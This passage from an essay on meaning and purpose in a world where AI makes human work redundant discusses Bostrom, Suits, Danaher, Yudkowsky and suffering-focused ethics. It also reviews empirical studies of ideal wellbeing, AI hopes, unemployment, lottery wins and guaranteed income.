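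Bostrom's last defence, social and cultural entanglement, is meant to identify purposes that people haven't just made up. Suppose that Anna cares about what Ben wants, and Ben wants her to do something herself. Then no machine can do it for her. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom, gives the example of a wedding speech. A couple who asked a friend to speak might be disappointed to learn that an AI wrote the speech, however good it was. Many traditions also require people to take part themselves. A family that sends robots to perform its rituals has not kept the rituals up, and if a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, perhaps only they can honour her.

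These ties let people be needed by someone else again, which the other defences can't do. Alexander finds parts of the idea gimmicky, such as a person pledging to be miserable unless a friend climbs Everest, so that the friend has somebody to save. I think the objection is right about cases where Ben adopts the wish only to keep Anna busy, since both know it is make-work. It doesn't apply to the wedding couple, who had their own reason for wanting the friend's words.

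Bostrom also suspects that utopians would notice reasons for acting that are easy to miss now. He compares these "quiet values" to stars, which are invisible until the sun goes down. While there is still injustice to fight and pain to prevent, it would be odd to give much weight to the beauty of one's life as a whole or to the wishes of one's ancestors. Once the urgent problems are solved, these values could reasonably matter more. Like the wedding speech, they often depend on who does something and why, so a machine couldn't fulfill them on a person's behalf.

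### Suits and the life of games

The idea of artificial purpose has an older and more exact statement in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue by the philosopher Bernard Suits about the insect in Aesop's fable who plays all summer and starves in the winter. Suits takes the grasshopper's side. His short definition is that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The full version has four parts:

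- a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole (Suits calls this the prelusory goal, from the Latin for play);
- the means that the rules permit, such as hitting the ball with a club;
- rules that forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole;
- the player's attitude of accepting those rules just because they make the activity possible.

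A superintelligent machine is no threat to golf, because winning is different from reaching the prelusory goal of getting the ball in the hole. As Suits points out in a passage that The Marginalian (2026) reprinted, the goal exists before and apart from any game, whereas winning makes sense only within one. A machine could put the ball in the hole in an instant, but it couldn't win the golfer's round for her, because someone who reaches the goal by forbidden means hasn't won.

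At the end of the book, Suits imagines a utopia where technology meets every need. In Mitchell's summary in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, people travel, talk and lie on beaches until they tire of it, and then turn to games. Some build houses by hand although machines could do it, and others do scientific research for the challenge. These are also games by Suits's definition, because the obstacles are unnecessary and people choose to face them.

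That makes his claim less surprising than it sounds. If machines can supply any result, then anyone who still works for one for the sake of the work is, by definition, playing a game. This doesn't mean utopians would only play games. Friends talking by a fire are not trying to overcome an obstacle, and neither is someone listening to music.

Suits himself saw a more serious difficulty. His utopians come to think that their lives are scarcely worth living if they are merely games. They persuade themselves, and then others, that a house made by people is more valuable than one made by a computer, and eventually they outlaw the computers. Carpentry and science become vital work again, and games go back to being pastimes. Mitchell takes this as a comment on how thin and changeable the line between work and play is. On a plainer reading, Suits doubted that people like us could find a life of nothing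 but games worth living once they knew it was one.

### Danaher's cyborgs and virtual worlds

The legal scholar John Danaher is more hopeful about games. In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, including many who think they enjoy it, and that society should hasten its end. He defines work as anything done for, or in the hope of, economic reward, so cooking dinner for one's children doesn't count. He worries much more about automation in the rest of life. It can block human achievement, make the world harder to understand, take over people's attention, and manipulate or dominate them. It can also turn them into moral patients, by which he means beings who receive wellbeing passively and no longer change anything.

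Danaher considers two ways to escape this. One is the cyborg utopia, in which people merge with machines to stay capable enough to matter. The woman with the cello would take the brain edit and every later upgrade, and go on contributing to music that unaltered humans could neither write nor follow. Danaher argues for the idea at length before rejecting it. Pitts summarizes the reasons in his review of *Automation and Utopia* for the science-fiction journal *Vector*. People who stay economically useful are likely to stay in employment, with everything Danaher dislikes about it, and a universal basic income would become less likely. Cyborgs would also depend more on machines, and the change could upset humanist values. The technology is also too far off to improve anyone's life soon.

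In Danaher's virtual utopia, people stop trying to keep up with machines and put their effort into worlds where the stakes are lower. He thinks that being virtual is a matter of degree, and that an activity is more virtual when less depends on it, so a chess club could belong to this utopia as well as a simulated planet. Unlike someone in Nozick's experience machine, the inhabitants could know where they were and deal with real people, to whom the usual moral rules would still apply.

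He prefers this utopia because it leaves room for skill, virtue and agency, and because nobody has to impose a single ideal on everyone else. One group can build cathedrals by hand while another plays politics in an invented empire. He also thinks it would be more stable and would keep people's lives connected to the outside world.

Pitts objects that Danaher doesn't show how the virtual utopia avoids the problems he found in the cyborg utopia, or how its inhabitants could protect themselves from exploitation by whoever owns the systems. This seems to me the weakest part of the proposal. Danaher criticizes the cyborg utopia for making people dependent on machines, but people who live much of their lives in simulations depend on machines too. The virtual utopia deals well with two of his five threats, since its inhabitants achieve things and are not passive. But someone who spends her days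 in a world that a company designed is, if anything, easier to distract and manipulate. Small clubs and games that the players run themselves would avoid most of these problems.

### Fun Theory as a set of design conditions

Ten years before Danaher's book, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky treated the problem as one of design in *The Fun Theory Sequence* (2009), a series of blog posts. He starts from George Orwell's complaint that authors seem unable to describe a utopia where anyone would want to live, and asks what a world would have to be like for people to go on enjoying it for a very long time. He ends with 31 "laws of fun", and four of his conditions bear directly on purpose.

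One is challenge. Making a video game easier doesn't always improve it, and he thinks the same is true of a life. Utopia should clear away drudgery to make room for difficult things worth doing.

He thinks people also need novelty, meaning they need to learn things they didn't already know. Another table leg with a slightly different pattern doesn't count, and he too uses Peer as a warning. Smarter minds see the general pattern sooner and get bored faster, but they can also take on subjects they couldn't understand before. He therefore wants people to become more intelligent over time, but slowly enough to absorb each change.

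What people do should have lasting consequences. Yudkowsky says that playing one brilliant video game after another doesn't make a life story, however absorbing each game is. This challenges a utopia of games, unless the games have lasting effects, such as the friendships or rivalries that players might form.

The remaining condition limits help so that people live by their own strength as far as possible, using their own minds and bodies and tools they understand. They should become more formidable over time, not weaker. Yudkowsky would rather have good, stable rules that are the same for everyone than a guardian that arranges each person's life for the best. For a similar reason, he dislikes the Culture, the utopia in Iain M. Banks's novels, where vastly superior artificial Minds overshadow the humans they live alongside.

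These conditions rule out idle comfort. A heaven with gold streets and no work sounds marvellous to an exhausted peasant when he first hears of it, but Yudkowsky asks what an ordinary day there would be like a few months later. The conditions also rule out pure bliss, though the argument for this won't persuade a hedonist. Engineers could make sure the peasant never tired of the gold streets, but Yudkowsky, like Nozick, thinks people want more than happiness. A scientist wants to make a discovery and to be happy about it, and a pill would supply only the happiness.

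Under Fun Theory, the cello student would have a good teacher and a cello that stays in tune, but no overnight edit. This is where the theory differs most from Bostrom's artificial purpose, in which people have every shortcut available and choose not to use it. Yudkowsky warns that extra options can leave people worse off, and would rather build a world where some shortcuts aren't available. The student's obstacle is then real to her, but somebody has decided to keep the edit from her, and she may reasonably question their right to do so.

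### Whether chosen obstacles can have real stakes

People often object to all these proposals by saying that an obstacle isn't real if a person chooses it and could remove it at any time. Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. If a genetic test and a perfect training plan could predict exactly how much every weightlifter will lift, competitions would come down to who missed the fewest sessions. If athletes had robot bodies, the richest would buy the best one. Team games might last longer, because no model could predict every gust of wind.

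One reply is that sport has never depended on necessity. A climber can already take a helicopter up a mountain, but her friends don't think less of her ascent for that. Millions of people care about the World Cup although nobody needs a ball to go into a net. Deep redundancy would widen the gap between the hard way and the easy way, but games have always had that gap.

The objection also conflates whether a goal is necessary with whether anything is at stake. Alexander picks out a suggestion Bostrom makes almost in passing, to set aside zones without any of utopia's protections. A climber who fell into a crevasse there would die, so her climb would have real stakes even though it was unnecessary. Alexander points out that she might lie in the crevasse shouting that she regrets her choice, so the society would need to decide beforehand whether a safe word brings rescue. A safe word would make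 the danger partly pretence, but without one the society would be letting people die to make their hobbies more exciting, which hardly fits a vision of the good life.

Suits has a parable about people who won't accept artificial limits. Two retired generals, Ivan and Abdul, have nothing to do, and the arbitrary rules of games annoy them so much that they cheat at everything. They decide that the only game left is a fight to the death. But they agree not to start before dawn, which is itself an artificial rule, so they never get the contest without artificial limits that they wanted.

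Stakes don't have to involve death, however. A woman who spends ten years on a novel can fail at it, and a man who tells a friend he loves her may lose the friendship. Utopia could keep risks like these without any special zones, as long as people don't edit away their disappointment. But these risks don't make anyone useful, and I suspect many people who ask for real stakes actually want to be useful.

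### Whether a meaningful life has to do any good

Thaddeus Metz, a leading philosopher of meaning in life, has a theory that supports that wish. As Hammerton presents the theory, a meaningful life is oriented towards the good in a way that produces value in the world. Bostrom accepts that people whose efforts were entirely redundant would not have meaningful lives by this standard. But he asks why it isn't enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good, which would be easier in utopia than it is now. He offers his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", which allows people to have meaningful lives without producing anything good.

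Bostrom may concede too much here. A surgeon who removes a burst appendix has done something valuable even if an equally good colleague was free to operate, so people can produce value even when others could have produced it instead. The case is harder when a machine would have operated better, because the patient is then worse off with the human surgeon. That is a reason to leave surgery to machines, but not to think that a woman who builds a sound table for her neighbours has produced nothing of value.

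Hammerton enjoyed the book on balance, though he makes two substantive criticisms. Bostrom says that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a loss of meaning, but doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other. Bostrom also shows that at least one plausible theory allows meaningful lives in utopia, but doesn't defend it against its rivals. Hammerton suggests that Bostrom might answer that technical value theory wasn't his aim. That excuses the omission, but the claim that utopia would be worth living in still depends on how pleasure and beauty weigh against meaning. A hedonist doesn't need to make that comparison, whereas anyone who counts achievement as a good has to say how much pleasure would compensate for losing it.

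He also expects many readers to wonder why deep redundancy deserves so much attention now. Bostrom answers that people will soon have to make consequential choices about the future, and that extreme cases are like a particle accelerator, breaking values apart to show what they consist of. Hammerton accepts both points but complains that Bostrom never returns to them. The example of the cello student partly shows how an extreme case can separate values. Until the skill could be installed overnight, she didn't need to know whether she wanted to play or to have learned.

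### Whose idea of purpose

The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing the book on his blog Overcoming Bias, thinks it quite unlikely that creatures like us will long remain rich, at peace and in full control of AI that is better than we are at everything. He is more interested in what that AI would do. He also finds the book's values parochial because Bostrom asks what would satisfy people much like himself, whom Hanson describes as left-leaning academics in rich Western countries. People in other times and places cared about honour, conquest and having countless descendants, and Bostrom has little to offer them. Values have changed a great deal in a few centuries, and Hanson expects them to change much more.

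The particle-accelerator answer meets the first complaint, since an experiment can be useful even if nobody expects to live in the accelerator. The second complaint is stronger, because someone who lives for honour might find golf and contemplation as empty as Bostrom would find a life of feuds. Part of the answer is that a society can't give everyone victory over everyone else, so some older purposes were never available to all. Danaher's many worlds would have room for the rest, including contests of honour among people who agree to them. Neither reply covers distant descendants whose values nobody can predict. Arena Magazine's reviewer, Ginevra Davis, adds that humans who lived to see such a world would want to change, and that most of its inhabitants wouldn't be human at all. Bostrom's defences are therefore most useful for people alive when human effort stopped mattering, who would start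 out with values much like ours.

### Relationships that never depended on being the best

A simpler reply is that much of what people live for never required them to be good at anything. In the interview, Greenberg suggests to Bostrom that people get much of their meaning from relationships, which could stay deep even if an agent could outdo everyone at every task. Amodei has said something similar. People love particular individuals, even when others are more capable. Parents keep a child's drawing on the fridge although any illustrator could do better, and people don't usually leave a friend when they meet someone wittier.

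Bostrom agrees that most of the natural purposes left in a solved world would come from ties like these, but he is less sure that people will choose to keep them. Greenberg mentions a friend who still prefers to discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but who already prefers the AI to some of her other friends. If AI companions become better listeners, people may need each other less often for conversation and support. Greenberg says it would matter a lot to him whether a companion was conscious. Bostrom answers that people might stop thinking about the question, and that some artificial companions might be conscious. He doesn't recommend a life among artificial companions, but he wonders whether the dislike of it is a generational prejudice.

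The reply from relationships is strongest against the argument about parenting. No one thinks an ordinary father should hand his daughter to the more patient couple next door, even if she would do slightly better there. She is attached to him, and he has a responsibility for her that the neighbours don't share. If the difference were large, her interests would count for more. Parents already leave surgery to surgeons and most mathematics teaching to schools, and with better machines they would probably have to give up more of what they now do for their children. A father could lose most of the work of parenthood and his daughter could still want to be with him.

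## What people say they want, and how they fare without paid work

Arguments about purpose in a solved world depend heavily on what philosophers expect people to find satisfying. Psychologists have asked people how good they would like their lives to be, and economists have studied what people do when they get money without working for it.

### How much people want when nothing limits them

Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, tested what they call the maximization principle, the idea that people would take as much of any good thing as they could get if nothing stood in their way. In their first study, 2,392 adults in Australia, Chile, China, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Peru, Russia and the United States chose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. The ends of the scales were extreme. For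 happiness, 0 meant "only sadness, no happiness ever" and 100 meant the reverse. Participants also wrote down their ideal IQ and how long they would like to live, first if they aged normally and then if a magic pill kept them young. In a second study, the team asked 5,650 people in 27 countries the same questions.

Most people chose ideals for themselves that were well below the maximum, and the averages were mostly between 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third chose complete health, but fewer than one in ten chose happiness without any sadness. The average ideal IQ was about 123, after the researchers capped a few enormous answers. The median participant wanted to live to 90 with normal ageing and to 120 with a pill that kept them young. Only 29% wanted to live forever, even if they stayed young.

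Hornsey and colleagues expected more moderate answers from what they call holistic cultures, where Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism has been the main influence. Many people in these cultures see good and bad experiences as depending on each other and constantly changing, so unbroken happiness may seem neither possible nor desirable. The prediction held in both studies. The average ideal was 74 in holistic cultures and 80 elsewhere in the first study, and 72 and 78 in the second. With the pill, the median ideal lifespan was 100 years in holistic cultures and 150 elsewhere. The two groups did not reliably differ overall in their ideals for society, such as the levels of crime, equality of opportunity or creativity.

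The averages for single countries, here from the second study, are less tidy.

| Country | Average ideal for oneself (0–100) | Average ideal IQ | Median ideal lifespan, normal ageing | Median ideal lifespan, eternal youth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 84 | 130 | 85 | 110 |
| Philippines | 82 | 124 | 85 | 200 |
| United States | 81 | 134 | 95 | 250 |
| China | 79 | 124 | 90 | 120 |
| Germany | 72 | 121 | 90 | 150 |
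| Japan | 71 | 124 | 85 | 100 |
| South Korea | 64 | 132 | 88 | 100 |

Germans were about as moderate as the Japanese, and the Chinese were less moderate than either. South Koreans had the lowest ideals for themselves of all 27 countries, yet wanted higher IQs than people in most of the others. The lifespans people chose with the pill changed especially sharply between the two studies. Peru's median rose from 150 years to 500, while China's fell from almost 200 to 120.

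People in some countries tend to avoid the ends of rating scales, which could make their ideals look more moderate than they are. Hornsey and colleagues reply that the cultural difference also appeared for IQ and lifespan, where participants wrote in their own numbers, and that people in the Philippines and Indonesia, two Asian countries outside their holistic group, had some of the highest ideals. The first reply is weaker because the difference in ideal IQ had almost disappeared by the second study (128 against 125).

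*Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, 2024) reports similar moderation among about 13,000 people in 49 countries. Only around 15% put the ideal level of life satisfaction at the maximum, and about a quarter did not want to be happier than they were, although they could have been. Krys and colleagues argue that maximum happiness is mainly an ideal of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Average ideals were higher in countries with more of those features, even after adjusting for how satisfied people there already were. But participants rated how "the ideal or perfect person" would describe their life, so some may have been thinking about what makes a person admirable instead of what they wanted for themselves.

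### What stated ideals can show

A woman who turns down a life with "no sadness ever" may be thinking of a friend's funeral, where she would want to grieve. If so, she cares about something besides happiness, as many people who refuse Nozick's experience machine seem to, but she might still want her life as a whole to go as well as possible. Similarly, some people may take "absolute freedom" to mean a society without laws. These studies are therefore evidence against the idea that people want the maximum of each single good, but not against the idea that they want as much wellbeing as they can get.

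They count even less against the maximising vision, which concerns the value of the whole future. A supporter of the total view could give everyone the moderately happy life they asked for and create as many such people as resources allowed. A hedonist could reply that people who prefer some sadness are mistaken about their own good.

The answers also depend on what people can imagine now. A woman of 40 who writes that she wants to live to 120 might well want another decade as she nears that age. Nobody in these studies had ever been offered a pill of eternal youth. Still, the results give planners a reason not to assume that everybody wants more of everything, and to let people choose different amounts.

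### What people hope AI will do

Surveys about AI cover nearer and more practical hopes. In a survey published by Anthropic (2026), the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States online in November and December 2025. Each person chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's came first (48%), followed by helping people with disabilities (36%). Technological progress and making life easier each got 23%. The least popular hopes included therapy and reducing loneliness, where AI would stand in for other people.

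On a separate list, 64% said they were at least somewhat worried about AI taking jobs, and 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves. People could choose only three hopes but could report any number of worries, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. For most tasks in their own work, a majority also wanted no AI involvement. The survey didn't separate losing a job from losing the pay, so they might not miss work if they had an income without it.

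In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), the company used a version of its AI system Claude to interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages during one week in December 2025. The main question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude then sorted each person's answer into one category:

- doing better work, with routine tasks left to AI: 18.8%
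- personal growth or better mental or physical health: 13.7%
- help with organising life: 13.5%
- more free time: 11.1%
- financial independence: 9.7%
- solving society's problems: 9.4%
- starting or expanding a business: 8.7%
- learning: 8.4%
- creative work: 5.6%

About 28% of these users wanted AI to help them do better work or build a business, and about 21% wanted free time or financial independence. The two groups aren't sharply separate, because many people began by talking about productivity but spoke of time with their families when the interviewer asked what it would make possible. One office worker in Colombia said that AI had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

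YouGov weighted its panel to match the American population, but people who join online panels may differ from others in ways that weighting doesn't correct. The interviews covered only people who already used Claude and chose to take part, so they can't show what the world wants. Anthropic acknowledges that these users had already found AI valuable, and that asking for their hopes first may have made them more positive. People asked what AI would do "for you" are also unlikely to answer with world peace, so more people probably care about society's problems than the 9.4% who mentioned them.

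Neither survey asked what kind of society people would want after AGI. But the hopes suggest that people think first of relief from illness and drudgery, which both visions could provide early on.

### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times as high and most people would be free of necessary work. He suggested sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, mainly to satisfy people's ingrained need to do some work. But he feared that the adjustment could cause something like a general nervous breakdown, of the kind he thought was already common among wealthy wives who no longer had to cook and clean.

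He was roughly right about income. Output per person has grown about five- or sixfold in the United States since he wrote, and somewhat less in Britain. Hours have fallen much less than he expected. Workers in both the United States and Germany averaged more than 2,000 hours a year around 1930. Americans now work about 1,800, or 35 a week averaged over the whole year, and Germans about 1,350, or 26 a week.

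Keynes himself gave part of the explanation when he allowed that people's desire to get ahead of their neighbours might have no limit. There are also more things to buy than in 1930, including medical treatments that did not exist then. The gains have gone disproportionately to some people, and many workers like their jobs. People have also taken free time in forms that average weekly hours don't measure. Someone who starts work at 22, retires at 65 and dies at 85 has spent only about half her life in the labour market.

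Since 1930, people choosing between work and leisure have had to give up an hour's pay for each extra hour off. If AGI drove the value of human labour close to zero, they would lose almost no pay by taking time off. So Keynes's mistake, though sometimes cited as proof that people will always find more work to do or don't really want leisure, may not show what they would choose after AGI.

### Marienthal

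While Keynes was imagining a wealthy society with too much leisure, the people of Marienthal, a village near Vienna, had the leisure without the wealth. The village had about 1,500 inhabitants and depended on a textile factory that closed at the start of the Depression. By the winter of 1931, roughly three-quarters of its families had nobody in regular work. *Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, describes what happened to them and is still the best-known study of unemployment.

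The researchers wanted to do something useful in the village while they observed it, so they handed out clothes, arranged free medical consultations and ran classes. They also kept files on the families, collected household budgets and school essays, asked people to write down how they spent a day, and measured how fast villagers walked along the main street.

The villagers had far more time than before and did less with it. Loans from the workers' library almost halved between 1929 and 1931, although borrowing had become free. Clubs lost members, and people who had followed politics closely stopped reading the party newspaper. Men walked slowly and kept stopping. When filling in their time sheets, they could hardly remember what they had done besides getting up, eating and going to bed. The women walked faster because they still had homes to run on very little money. Even so, some of them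 told the researchers that they would happily go back to the factory, both for the wages and to be around other people.

Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job gives the day a structure, brings people into contact with others outside the family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them a status and keeps them active. The villagers of Marienthal lost all of these at once and were also desperately poor, so their case can't show how much harm any one loss did.

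Poverty mattered a great deal. The families that the researchers called unbroken had an average of 34 schillings a month per adult (counting each child as a fraction of an adult), while those they called apathetic had 19. Relief payments fell over time and stopped altogether for some families. People could also lose relief for doing useful work, as one man did after he helped fell trees in exchange for firewood. The researchers had no comparable village that had kept its factory, so they had to rely on records and memories of Marienthal before the closure.

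### Money without a job loss

Lotteries come closer to separating money from work, because chance decides who gets it. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed a large sample of Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. It compared winners of large prizes with similar players who hadn't won them, using methods of analysis chosen in advance. The winners were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, with no sign that the effect was fading. This contradicts the popular belief that lottery winners soon end up no better off.

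The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. According to the Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, the survey measured happiness on a scale from extremely unhappy to extremely happy, and mental health with questions about topics such as anxiety, sleep and feeling important. Lindqvist and colleagues found that winners were more satisfied with their finances, which seems to explain much of the rise in overall satisfaction. Someone can be more satisfied with her life without feeling much happier from day to day.

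The study provides little evidence about life without work, since most lottery winners keep working. Cesarini and others found in a 2017 study that Swedish winners reduced their earnings only modestly. Sweden also has a generous welfare state, so a prize there may relieve less fear of poverty than it would elsewhere.

The best evidence for the United States comes from a trial run by the non-profit research organisation OpenResearch. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois who received $1,000 a month for three years, whether or not they worked, and a control group of 2,000 who received $50 a month. Participants were between 21 and 40 at the start and were randomly assigned to the two groups. Their average household income was about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%.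 According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments because Altman believed that some form of basic income might become necessary as AI replaced workers.

In the latest version of the paper, from September 2025, Vivalt and colleagues report the following effects of the larger payment:

- Recipients earned about $1,800 a year less than the control group, a fall of about 5%.
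- The share of recipients in work was 3.9 percentage points lower.
- Recipients worked between one and two hours a week less, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount.
- The largest share of the extra time went to leisure. Recipients spent no more time on childcare, exercise or improving themselves.
- Recipients who had jobs did not have better ones than workers in the control group.
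- Measures of wellbeing rose in the first year and then returned to the control group's level.

So the great majority of people who would have worked without the money also worked with it. The reduction may have differed by age. In an exploratory analysis, OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on employment found no significant effect among people over 30, but recipients under 30 were about 4 percentage points less likely to have a job.

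Recipients also came to value work slightly more. In OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on attitudes to work, an index of how important people thought work was for individuals and society rose by 2%, and support for requiring people to work to get government health insurance also rose. Several recipients told interviewers that earning their own living was central to how they saw themselves. One, Genevieve, said that having a job "makes you feel better" than leaning on other people. OpenResearch concludes that people worked less because the cash let them choose jobs that suited them and their families, not because they valued work less. The claim about job choice is hard to reconcile with the lack of any improvement in job quality, and the interviews it relies on focus on people who moved from unemployment into work.

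The Swedish winners' satisfaction lasted and the American recipients' improvement in wellbeing did not, but the payments in the two studies were very different. A winner can keep a large prize and feel secure for years. The Americans spent nearly all of each payment and knew that the money would stop after three years. The first year also overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, when extra cash may have been unusually reassuring. A permanent income large enough to live on might have a different effect from either.

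### What money replaces

Unearned income replaces lost wages, and if it is secure, it also removes much of the fear of poverty. The Swedish results suggest that this alone makes people lastingly more satisfied. Money can also buy substitutes for some of the other things a job provides, such as a club membership or a weekly course, but people have to organise these themselves. In Marienthal, readers stopped coming to the library even though it was free.

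Status depends on where the money comes from and what other people think of it. Neither a retired banker living on her investments nor a man living on unemployment benefit does paid work, but neighbours probably admire her and may look down on him. Genevieve's remark suggests that even an unconditional payment can feel like dependence when everyone else is expected to earn a living.

Of the things people lose when they leave paid work, being needed is the one that money does least to replace. A nurse who wins the lottery and resigns can spend her days however she likes, but her patients no longer need her. She might be needed elsewhere, by a grandchild she looks after or at a hospice where she volunteers, as long as there is still something useful for her to do.

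### Why unemployment is a poor guide to a society without work

The unemployed are unhappy partly because they live among people with jobs. In a 2003 study of British households, the economist Andrew Clark found that losing a job hurt people less where more of those around them were also out of work. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed people in Germany became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although they had no job before or after. People who retired straight from work showed no such rise. Once the unemployed retired, society no longer expected them to work, and they seem to have stopped feeling that they were failing.

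Free time is also worth less when nobody is available to share it. Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim (2014) found that unemployed Americans, like those with jobs, felt better at weekends and worse when Monday came. The unemployed had just as much time off during the week, but their friends were at work. If nobody needed a job, weekdays could be more like weekends, with friends free to spend time together.

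Unemployment differs from life after AGI in other ways. Most unemployed people didn't choose to stop working, have to keep applying for jobs and don't know how long their savings will have to last. They also lack the leisure culture that Bostrom recommends, though nobody knows how well such a culture would work.

Marienthal is a partial exception. Most of the village was out of work together, yet its people still withdrew from books, clubs and politics, so sharing unemployment with their neighbours was evidently not enough to keep them active. They were also poor, they were waiting for a factory to reopen, and other Austrians still judged a man by his trade. Their experience shows that people don't automatically organise their free time, but those with money and several decades to develop new customs might do better.

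The same differences limit the encouraging evidence. Lottery winners, pensioners and the recipients in the American trial all lived in societies that still needed human work, and most could find something useful to do if they wanted to. The women of Marienthal still had structured days because their families depended on them to cook and mend clothes. Under Bostrom's deep redundancy, machines would do that work too, and researchers have not studied any group that lived without such work.

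## Ethical views that put the absence of suffering first

Severe suffering is bad on every account of wellbeing, and a society could try to end it without first settling how people should spend their days. Philosophers disagree about how much that would matter compared with everything else a future might contain. Suffering-focused ethics is the family of views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Gloor (2016), in *The case for suffering-focused ethics*, points out that most of these views are pluralistic, meaning that other things matter too. Supporters and critics alike often run together four claims:

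- Preventing suffering is more urgent than creating an equal amount of happiness.
- Some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it.
- Only suffering counts, so happiness has no value except when it prevents suffering.
- A state free of any craving for change is already as good as a state can be.

A doctor who thinks pain is more urgent than joy may still believe that enough happiness in the world outweighs a great deal of pain. The claim about craving is only about what is good for one person at one moment, so someone can accept it and still care about achievement or justice.

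### Suffering as the more urgent problem

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known case that relieving suffering is more urgent than increasing happiness. He held that a suffering person makes a direct appeal for help, and that there is no similar call to make someone happier who is already doing well. He proposed reducing avoidable suffering as a principle for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny.

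Magnus Vinding defends the same asymmetry in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020). The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* presents his argument that a neutral absence of happiness is not a moral problem. On this view, a woman with a kidney stone needs help now, but nothing is wrong with a woman sitting calmly on a bench, even if she could be ecstatic instead.

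In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord replies that Popper's example mixes two contrasts, because the suffering man is also the worse off of the two. Ord suggests a case that separates them, in which you could either spare a very fortunate person a minor pain or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Anyone who would rather help the wretched person is probably moved, at least in part, by concern for the worst off. The kidney stone example has the same weakness.

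Ord also doubts that it makes sense to give suffering extra weight, since there is no natural unit for comparing it with happiness. If the unit is moral importance, a unit of suffering and a unit of happiness matter equally by definition. If the unit is contribution to a person's own wellbeing, the extra weight can make an outcome count as worse even though everyone in it is better off. Suppose everyone in a town trains for a race, and each accepts 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness. Each person gains 5 units overall, but if suffering has three times the weight, each person's training scores 10 − 15 = −5, and it would have been better to stop them.

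A defender could give extra weight only to suffering that one person bears for another's benefit. This fits Popper's particular objection to letting one man's pleasure make up for another man's pain. The runners could then train, since they suffer for their own benefit, and the extra weight would apply only when a society makes some people suffer so that others can be happy.

A utopia on this view would look much like the common-sense utopia, with resources going first to anyone still in pain. Supporters of the view could also favour settling distant galaxies if the happiness there were great enough.

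### Suffering that no happiness can outweigh

Other philosophers think there is some suffering that no amount of happiness could outweigh. Ord attributes a view of this kind to David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology and denies that any amount of happiness could justify the horrors of Auschwitz.

One argument for the view is that the total view lets enough lives barely worth living outweigh torment. In one world, a billion people have wellbeing of 90 each, for a total of 90 billion. In another, ten billion people are in torment at −100 and two trillion have lives barely worth living at 1. The second world's total is −1 trillion + 2 trillion, or 1 trillion, so the total view ranks it higher. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Ajantaival (2021), in *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives*, stresses that non-hedonists face the same problem if they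 let enough knowledge, beauty or justice outweigh the torment.

Ord's reply is an argument from continuity:

1. Arrange pains in a long sequence from agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next.
2. Each pain is only finitely many times as bad as the one below it.
3. So agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick. With 20 steps and a factor of ten at each, it would be 10²⁰ times as bad.
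4. Some amount of happiness, such as a happy year, outweighs a pinprick.
5. There is no limit to how much value additional happiness can add.
6. So enough happiness outweighs agony, and by similar steps it outweighs the agony of a million people.

To resist this argument, a defender must hold that one pain is infinitely worse than another that feels almost the same, that at some point one more pinprick makes things infinitely worse, or that the value of happiness has an upper limit. Ord finds all three claims unintuitive but can imagine somebody accepting one. The upper limit seems the least strange, since some philosophers accept it for other reasons. A defender might also say that pain becomes infinitely worse at the point where a person would give up anything to make it stop. That would at least explain why the threshold is there, though two pains on either side of it could still be very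 similar.

On this view, people in a utopia could still have broken hearts and stubbed toes, but their society would guarantee that nobody was in agony, and that guarantee would take priority over everything else. If no happiness can make up for agony, then filling other solar systems with happy people is worse than staying at home whenever it adds even a small chance of agony, unless the settlers would also prevent some agony.

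### When only suffering counts

Strict negative utilitarianism holds that an act is right if and only if it leads to the least suffering. Ord writes that no mainstream philosopher has ever supported any form of negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* calls this inaccurate and cites several academics who have described their own views as negative utilitarian or close to it, including Gustaf Arrhenius, Krister Bykvist and J. W. N. Watkins.

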